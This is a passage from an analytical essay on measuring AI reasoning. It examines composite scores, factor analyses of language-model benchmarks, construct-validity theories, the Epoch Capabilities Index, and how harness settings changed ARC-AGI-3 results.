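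Percentiles can also distort differences. If most people get 19 or 20 out of 20 on an easy test, a model that gets 18 ranks near the bottom despite making only two mistakes. At the top of the scale, a sample of a few hundred people cannot distinguish a very good model from an extraordinary one.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This does not quite follow, because the people it beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at memory. In the extreme case, everyone in the sample could be better than the system at one or more of the faculties.

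Item-response models, which are standard in educational testing, estimate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions it gets right. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Two models can take different questions and still receive scores on the same scale, and a question that every model answers correctly has almost no effect on how they compare.

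Item response models need answers from many test-takers to give stable estimates, but there are far fewer language models than schoolchildren, and many language models are closely related. Item response models are also reflective, meaning they assume that one ability, or a small number of them, produces the answers. They still produce a score when that assumption is false. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether 25 well-chosen questions could recover the average of the three refusal benchmarks. Reversing the score that pointed the wrong way helped more than choosing the questions carefully. The paper notes that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

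### The case for having one number

A single number is easy to remember and track over time, and it lets people make forecasts that others can check. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use the total score by Hendrycks and colleagues for this purpose. Khoja, a co-author of the score, forecasts a 50% chance that some system will reach 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a forecast would be hard to state in one sentence or to judge afterwards with only a profile. Even with the total, graders would have to agree on how to apply the tests.

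The score gives much weaker support to the article's description of AI as already halfway to AGI. The last ten points may be harder to gain than the first ten, so half the points may not mean half the effort or time. The figure also depends on the method. From nearly the same component scores, GPT-5 gets 24% by Fourati's method, 57% with equal weights and about 64% with Reynolds's.

We can infer more about individual abilities from the total as it approaches 100. With ten abilities worth 10 points each, a system at 57% could score zero on four of them. A system at 95% must have at least 5 points for every ability, so its strengths can hide much less weakness. The five missing points can still matter, because they could be all the points that Hendrycks and colleagues award for deduction, theory of mind and planning.

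## Whether the tasks measure one ability

Researchers need evidence that one ability underlies scores on induction, deduction and planning tasks before they can treat the total as a measure of reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from factor analysis, which Spearman and Carroll used on people's test scores and researchers now use on those of language models.

### From a table of scores to factors

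The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Suppose five models got these percentages:

| | Number series | Matrices | Block stacking | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model Q | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Model R | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Model S | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Model T | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The two induction tests correlate at 0.90 and the two planning tests at 0.93. All four correlations between an induction test and a planning test are within 0.09 of zero, so how well a model continues number series is almost no help in predicting how well it stacks blocks. Two latent factors, one for each pair of tests, would reproduce this pattern well, but a single factor could not.

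Real studies need many more models, because with only five, almost any pattern of correlations can arise by chance. If one factor underlies every test and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Researchers work backwards, looking for loadings that come close to the observed correlations, and add another factor if one leaves too much unexplained.

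With two tests of each kind of reasoning, all with loadings of 0.8, the main possibilities look like this:

| | Correlation between tests of the same kind | Correlation between tests of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Three unrelated abilities | 0.64 | 0 |
| Three abilities that correlate at 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

People's scores on cognitive tests usually resemble the last row.

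Even the first row would not establish a single reasoning ability, because the same factor might also explain scores on tests that need no reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes this point about mathematics. If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on a geography quiz, there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability. A study of reasoning should therefore include tests of plain recall and check that the reasoning tests correlate more strongly with one another than with the recall tests.

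### Early results from language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) was, by its own account, the first factor study of language models. It used 29 models from 2021 to early 2023 and 34 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests, and found three factors, which it named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to Kearns, the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance that the tasks shared, more than either of the other factors, and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning.

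Before the analysis, the study's first author labelled each task with the ability it seemed to require. The analysis grouped tasks labelled as inductive or mathematical reasoning under the reasoning factor, and tasks labelled as deductive reasoning under the comprehension factor, alongside tests of factual knowledge. This could mean that induction and deduction were separate abilities in those models. But one of the tasks labelled as inductive was BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, which has little in common with a number series. The three factors also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. This is not surprising, because the study had fewer models than tasks.

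In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger sample of 591 models, which they obtained by removing near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They tried to group the tests by abilities from CHC theory, including fluid reasoning and domain knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The results did fit a structure with a general factor behind every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and domain knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

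That is much closer to the pattern a single ability would produce, but most of the tests came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The general factor may therefore reflect knowledge at least as much as reasoning.

### Larger training runs raise every score

Models trained with more compute, meaning more calculation, tend to score higher on nearly every test. Two tests that have nothing else in common will therefore still correlate across a group of models that range from small to very large. Age can have the same effect among schoolchildren aged 5 to 16, where those with bigger feet know more words because they are older.

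A partial correlation estimates what would remain if every model had the same compute. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with compute, it is

r₁₂·c = (r₁₂ − r₁c·r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

If two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with compute, their correlation after controlling for compute is (0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or about 0.28. One test then accounts for 64% of the total variance in the other, but about 8% of the variance that compute leaves unexplained.

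The partial correlation depends heavily on the correlations with compute. It would be 0.44 if both were 0.80, but slightly negative if both were 0.90. Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, so researchers often have to estimate it, and a modest error in the estimate can change the conclusion.

A low partial correlation also doesn't prove that the tests measure different abilities. More compute might improve a single reasoning ability that raises both scores. Holding compute fixed would then remove most of the differences in that ability, and the two tests would look nearly unrelated even though they measured the same thing.

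Kearns measured how size affects the performance of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person. The 19 tasks include logical deduction, spotting formal fallacies and tracking objects as people swap them, but also detecting sarcasm and recommending films. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic task about who is telling the truth.

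After Kearns removed the effect of each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the overlap between tasks but apparently not most of it. Some of the remaining overlap may still be due to compute, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters.

Kearns compared several factor models. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In a version that included the language models' number of parameters and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the standard version largely reflected the size of the language models.

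In another of Kearns's own results, a version with the S-shaped curve but without the number of parameters gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the number of parameters, broke up the dominant factor. The curve treats a gain from 90% to 95% as larger than a gain from 50% to 55%. The number of large abilities that appear in these data therefore depends on how the researcher scales the scores. All four versions fitted acceptably by the usual standards, so fit alone cannot show which scaling is right. Researchers can also mix the factors in new proportions without changing the fit, which alters how much of the variance each factor seems to explain.

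### Models are related to one another

Factor analysis of people usually assumes that the sample represents a wider population. The models on a public leaderboard are a poor sample because many are versions of the same few base models with different further training. Developers also choose which models to release, and may hold back the ones that did badly in their own tests.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) calculated principal components from the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Principal components are weighted sums of the scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The first three captured 76%, 15% and 6% of it. The researchers then repeated the analysis separately for the families of models built on each of the eight most common base models. Five families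 gave nearly the same three dimensions, but the other three differed clearly. An analysis of the whole leaderboard therefore depends partly on which base models people built on most often.

For four of the base models, the data fitted a chain in which general problem-solving supports instruction-following, and instruction-following supports advanced mathematics. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tested the second link by training models on IFEval, a benchmark of following instructions exactly:

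| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Mathematics improved a little in the two Qwen models and not at all in the other two, so the experiment supports the link for Qwen at most. Gemma-2-9B was not one of the four models that fitted the chain. The researchers suggest that following instructions helps because a mathematics benchmark requires answers in a precise format. The same could be true of syllogisms and block puzzles. If models lose marks for badly formatted answers on both tests, the scores will correlate even if the tests require completely different reasoning.

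### Two abilities within planning

The studies so far used broad collections of tests. Huang and colleagues looked only at planning, and found that one ability was not enough to explain the results even there. They gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight types. Some types concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. For example, if a red block is on top of a blue block that has to be moved, every successful plan must at some point leave nothing on top of the blue block.

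The best account of the answers had two abilities, which combine by multiplication:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model with a 90% chance of handling the first part of a question and a 30% chance of handling the second has a 27% chance of answering correctly. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, as it could if the formula added the abilities.

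Huang and colleagues used statistical models to predict answers that they had left out of the fit. A model with a single ability predicted 84.7% of them correctly. A model that added two abilities together did no better, and one that multiplied them predicted 86.1% correctly. The improvement is small, but the comparison suggests that the two abilities are not interchangeable.

The first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, covers the questions about single steps. It improved in larger models and when models reasoned before answering. The second, structural enumeration, covers the questions about what is reachable, and it barely improved with model size or reasoning beforehand. This may be partly because the questions were too hard for progress to show. On the hardest type, which asks about actions that can never become possible, the models got 2.9% right when they had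 to write the answer themselves and about 63% on a yes-or-no version. The second ability may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to write an exact answer without being given one to judge.

An experiment gives better evidence than the correlations. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what could be reached, its score on one of the reachability tasks rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Its estimated structural ability also rose, while its operational ability stayed about the same. The results for required facts fit this pattern less well, because the list lowered the score slightly, from 53.8% to 52.3%, while a general memory aid raised it to 65.4%.

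If this division holds up, a single planning score averages two different abilities. Operational reasoning could also be closer to judging syllogisms than to the other half of planning, because working out what an action changes means applying stated rules to stated facts, much as in deduction. Testing this would require giving the same models separate tests of induction, deduction and both kinds of planning question, which none of the studies above did.

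### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI goes in the opposite direction and puts many benchmarks on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies an item-response model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It predicts a model's score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. ARC-AGI and a benchmark called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with that capability should score 50% on either, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope:

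| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. The benchmarks can be compared because some models were tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales the other values to match.

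The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Its index, a single number for each model, predicted scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The index was also good at predicting the length of tasks that models can complete, which is measured by how long the tasks take people and is not part of the index. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

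Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that one number does not fully capture what a model can do, and that they assumed it does for simplicity. Their predictions tended to be too low for Claude models on a coding benchmark and too high on one that requires interpreting images, while the reverse was true for Google's Gemini models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component of benchmark scores gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half the variance. The second component, which is only borderline significant, is high for models that are good at operating software and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at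 math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better in software than their overall index would suggest. Their underperformance in mathematics may be shrinking, since the two newest models in that comparison scored within a point of their overall index.

### Why one scale can fit many abilities

In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, correlate nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same category. This pattern suggests that the benchmarks measure one ability, but Epoch AI warns that compute and release date, which its index does not correct for, both push the correlations up. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

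Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce nearly the same scores. In the one it calls "deep", a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if improvement in one area carried over to the rest.

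Psychologists had a similar argument about Spearman's general factor. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the factor could appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.60. A single factor with loadings of about 0.77 would fit all the correlations very well, although no single process contributes to every test.

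The same could be true of reasoning tests for language models. Number series, syllogisms and block puzzles all require a model to read instructions, keep track of earlier results, avoid small mistakes and write the answer in the right form. Those shared demands could produce a strong common factor even if finding a rule, checking an argument and searching for a plan had nothing else in common.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need to decide whether the tasks measure one ability. They propose measuring how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks, and how its success declines as the tasks get harder, without assuming that a hidden trait explains the results. This is enough to show how a model does on tasks like the ones tested, but anyone who wants to infer planning ability from performance on syllogisms still needs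 to know whether the two have a common cause.

Training experiments can test more directly than correlations whether the tasks measure one ability. If a researcher trains a model only on syllogisms and it also gets better at number series and block puzzles, the tasks must share something. The copy of Llama 3.1 8B solved a number series after training on deduction, but a single item can't show whether the training improved a shared reasoning ability or just made the model more careful.

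### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also check whether a model uses the same internal components for different tasks. The clearest test would be to find and disable the components it relies on for syllogisms, then see what else it gets worse at. If its performance fell as much on number series and block puzzles as on syllogisms, while factual recall stayed intact, that would be strong evidence of a shared reasoning mechanism. If only its performance on syllogisms fell, at least part of the mechanism would be separate.

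*H-Probes* (2026) used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. While models worked on artificial tree puzzles, the probes could recover the structure of a branching tree, such as how deep a point lies and how far apart two points are. The probes found a similar structure when models solved GSM8K word problems, and removing it gave some evidence that the models used it. This suggests that models represent nested steps in a similar way in two quite different tasks. But the trees were small, and removing one pattern of activity can disturb others that overlap with it. Models could also represent two problems in the same way but solve them differently.

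Huang and colleagues used probes to test whether models that fail at planning lack the necessary information or fail to use it. They compared the models' judgments of whether proposed answers were valid with predictions from a probe of the models' internal activity. The models were right 50% of the time on average and the probe 66%. On questions about what an action changes, the probe was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right when the model was wrong. On two of the three kinds of question about what is reachable, the probe was right only about 58% of the time.

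This fits the idea of two planning abilities, one where the models often have the information but fail to express it, and another where much of it may be missing. It also makes test scores harder to compare, because two models with the same score could be failing for different reasons. The probe results are not conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form and can find information that the model never uses. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activity that the probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes.

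## Whether narrow tasks can stand in for reasoning at large

People who read that a model judged 95% of syllogisms correctly usually want to know whether it can do other tasks, such as finding the gap in a proof, explaining an odd laboratory result or sorting out a family's travel bookings. The score helps only if performance on syllogisms carries over to these tasks, and it can fail to carry over in two ways.

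Real work may require skills that a puzzle doesn't test. A block puzzle lists every legal move, but an engineer moving a company's database to a new system has to find out what the system will allow, so a model could solve the puzzle and fail at the job. A puzzle can also fail a model for lacking a skill that the work doesn't require. A model that miscounts the squares in a long Sokoban corridor may still plan the database move well, because that job doesn't involve counting rows of identical characters.

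A low score on one narrow task can badly understate what a model can do elsewhere. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6, dated July 2026, at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive games that followed it. By the end of that month, the model had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks.

### Three accounts of construct validity

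Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what would justify treating a score as a measure of reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts and asks which suits language models.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed the most demanding account of test validity in 2004. On their causal account, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. For a number series test, researchers would have to locate the mechanism inside a model that finds rules and show that weakening it lowers the score. For a syllogism test, they would have to show that the model's answers come from a mechanism for checking arguments and not from how believable the conclusions are.

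Freiesleben thinks there is too little evidence from inside language models to support a causal account of reasoning ability. Researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. If defenders of the account instead define the ability as the behaviour itself, the account is no longer causal, because a model's good answers about other people's beliefs don't cause its good answers about syllogisms.

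Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a test's scores. A syllogism test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A law firm that used one to choose a model for checking contracts would have to justify every step from the score to the decision. It would need evidence that the items represent syllogisms in general, and that models which judge syllogisms well also read contracts well. It would also have to consider how a wrong choice would affect clients. Similarly, a company that used a number-series test to choose a model for fault-finding would need evidence that models good at finding rules in numbers are also good at finding them in machine logs.

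Kane's account of validity includes no claim about what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it explains little about what reasoning is, and that it makes validity depend on so many considerations that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Kane himself accepts that a theoretical construct usually needs some other foundation.

Freiesleben finds that foundation in the oldest of the three accounts, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the set of expected relations between abilities and observable results. Reasoning, for example, is the ability that certain tasks draw on, that rises with working memory and that has little to do with emotional intelligence. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these expectations.

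The designers of a series test would first need items that represent the whole task, such as both 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and Monday, Wednesday, Friday. They would also have to justify the answer key and check that the items are not in the models' training data. A second series benchmark by an independent team should then rank models in much the same order. A company that wants to use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms would also have to check that models with higher scores fill in the forms more accurately.

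Researchers then combine the series test with syllogisms and other tasks into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities. Its correlation with working memory should be clearly positive, and its correlation with social intelligence close to zero. A high correlation where theory predicts none suggests that the test also measures something irrelevant. Freiesleben cites a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Measuring what matters*, as evidence that many current benchmarks have this fault.

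### Where the preferred account runs into trouble

Freiesleben makes a good case that researchers should write down what they expect before they build a benchmark. The statistical checks are harder to use on language models, because compute and release date push up the correlations between nearly all benchmarks. Almost any reasoning test will therefore correlate with working memory, as it should, but also with social intelligence, as it should not. Researchers would have to compare models of similar size and age before they could learn much from either result.

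The choice of network also determines what counts as a failure. Hendrycks and colleagues make theory of mind part of reasoning, so a strong correlation between theory-of-mind questions and syllogisms would support their scheme. On Freiesleben's network, the same correlation would suggest that the benchmark measures something it shouldn't. Freiesleben accepts that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. However, the example network follows CHC theory only loosely, since it includes planning among the theory's reasoning tasks, although Carroll's list under fluid intelligence leaves it out.

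When the scores contradict the network, the contradiction does not show whether the test or the theory is wrong. For instance, some studies find models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is sensible in 2026, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never have to give up a theory.

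Borsboom objected that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so a test that lacks them has a problem on any account. The more practical problem for someone choosing a model is that number series, syllogisms and memory tests could all correlate exactly as the network predicts without any of them predicting which model fills in a tax form correctly. Only comparing the test scores with results on the forms themselves would show whether they do.

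### Measuring breadth instead of reasoning

Dhar and colleagues would drop the construct altogether. They start from the average performance of a model M over all the tasks in its environment:

E(M) = Σ q(t) · f(t)

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is the share of the environment that the task makes up. (Their more general form of the average also covers infinitely many tasks.) They illustrate the idea with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. A robot tuned only for handball and badminton plays both well but fails at polo. An engineer who tries to build in "athletic intelligence" finds that the three sports place incompatible demands on the design. An engineer who optimises for all three sports needs no theory of athletic ability.

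The formula is a weighted sum, like the composite scores for reasoning, so someone still has to choose the weights, q. An accountant and a physicist give a model quite different tasks, so the same model has a different average for each of them. The accountant can choose her weights by counting how often she does each task in a week, but no one can determine the relative importance of induction and planning that way.

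Dhar and colleagues add that models with the same average score can fail on different tasks. One may miss a few very easy tasks and another only the hardest. The researchers therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate how far the successes spread along the difficulty scale. They consider a model more general when its successes are less spread out.

A generality score can mislead without a measure of capability beside it, because it describes how orderly a model's failures are. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The generality formula gives the first a score of about 1.2 and the second about 0.4, although the second can do everything the first can and more.

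### Whether puzzle scores predict other performance

Dhar and colleagues also examined whether models that score higher on ARC-AGI are more useful. They plotted ARC-AGI scores against scores on LMArena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, and found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena. They found similar results for science questions, extracting names from text, and programming questions.

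This counts against treating ARC-AGI as a general guide to quality, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. People may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and extracting names takes little reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 was also very hard for models in 2025, and a test can't predict much when most models score close to zero.

By late 2026 the scores covered a much wider range. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 entries with scores on both ARC-AGI-2, the still grids, and ARC-AGI-3, the games. Some of them are:

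| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100 |

Across all 19 entries, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.89, so a model that did better on the grids usually did better on the games. The size of a model's game score was much harder to predict from its grid score. No entry below 82% on the grids got more than about 10% on the games, but the three entries between 90% and 93% got 8%, 30% and 97%. A high score on the grids seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for a high score on the games. Differences in how ARC Prize ran the models explain part of the spread.

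Predicting performance on the games is easier than predicting performance in paid work, because the games are still puzzles from the same designers. Burnell and colleagues say that the link between their tests and real-world performance still needs empirical study. In the closest evidence so far, Ho and colleagues found that an index of many benchmarks was a better predictor of the length of tasks a model could complete than a typical benchmark was. This favours broad collections over any one narrow test, but newer models both score higher on benchmarks and complete longer tasks, which inflates every such result.

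A researcher could measure what a puzzle score adds by first predicting performance from information available without running the test, such as a model's release date. Suppose release date alone accounts for 60% of the variation in how well models repair real software faults, and release date and a syllogism score together account for 62%. The syllogism score would then add almost nothing to the prediction, even if it correlated strongly with repair performance.

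Mathematics is a harder case for ARC Prize's organisers, who run the games. Faisal reports that they connect ARC-AGI-3 with two mathematical results of 2026: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In their view, proofs and games require the same skills of finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. The timing fits, since models mastered the games in September and the Riemann proof came in November. But GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture while it was scoring 7.8% on the games, so either it lacked most of these skills and didn't need them for the proof, or it had them and the games failed to detect them.

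### Whether training on puzzles improves other reasoning

If a model trained only on logic grids then writes better code, it may have learned something quite mundane from them, such as writing longer answers, checking them or putting the result where the marking program reads it.

Controls can separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test, and 46% after training on logic grids. A second copy, trained for just as long on grids with randomly chosen answers, scores 44%. Learning to solve the grids accounts for about 2 of the 6 points, and the other 4 come from some effect of the training that doesn't depend on correct answers. The researchers should also test plain factual recall, because an improvement there would suggest that the training had a general effect and did not specifically improve reasoning.

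Small experiments have given mixed results. Training on deduction helped Llama 3.1 8B with one number series, but when Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to follow instructions, it did not get better at mathematics.

Specialised training can even go with worse results nearby, as Pandey and colleagues found when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B newly generated word problems.

How much we can infer from a score about other kinds of reasoning depends on how the system learned to get it. A network with 76 million parameters, built for a single kind of puzzle, solved over a third of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but nobody would expect it to explain a contract. The same score from a general language model that had seen few such puzzles would be better evidence of broad ability. Developers can generate unlimited syllogisms and block puzzles, and the more they train a model on these, the less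 we can infer from a high score about anything else.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its low scores

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Nobody explains the rules, the objects or the goal. The player has to try things, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

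The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. A model gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. A lower score can come from unsolved levels or from extra actions, so 7.8% does not mean the model solved 7.8% of the games.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI systems. The human score is the reference point, which most individuals fall short of. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

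ARC Prize at first looked for the cause of the low scores in the models. It examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that three recurring errors explained why both scored below 1%. When Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times GPT-5.6's score, ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 had translated some of the games into algebra, which no earlier model had done in these tests.

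### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI was puzzled by the 7.8% score because GPT-5.6 Sol, the version ARC Prize had tested, had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

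After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early discoveries as well.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, so the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, already worked this way. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, the model completed all six levels.

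The tripling starts from 13.3%, because the 7.8% came from a different, semi-private set of games. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 beat Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but this compares a score on the public games with one apparently from the semi-private games. The semi-private games were harder for GPT-5.6 under the official harness. If the ratio between its scores on the two sets stayed the same, its new score on the semi-private games would be about 22%.

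The original result measured how well GPT-5.6 could play while repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize had not set out to test the skill of rebuilding an understanding from a list of moves, and people using ChatGPT rarely depend on it. But the harness doesn't fully explain the original result, since the model still scored below the estimated human average after OpenAI fixed both problems.

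The episode also casts doubt on the earlier diagnosis from 160 runs. When OpenAI's researchers read the transcripts, they too thought the model seemed not very bright. A transcript shows that a model keeps misunderstanding a game, but it may not show that someone has removed the memory the model needs to understand it. OpenAI found this out by changing the settings and rerunning the games. The experiment also illustrates the problem Freiesleben describes, in which a surprising score could be the fault of the test or of the theory, and in this case the test was at least partly to blame.

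### Testing the model or the harness

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, accepted the changes. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He acknowledged that comparisons could be unequal if companies used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

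ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
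|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. A likely explanation is that much of the reasoning in the Standard harness went into recovering what the model had already understood. Medium effort cost more than maximum effort with that harness because the model took more actions to finish the games.

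These results also support OpenAI's account of July. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and found a similar effect on a newer model.

With the standard harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra, a very large gain for two months. Many people instead compared GPT-5.6's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW points out that Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, so that gap reflects better conditions as well as a better model.

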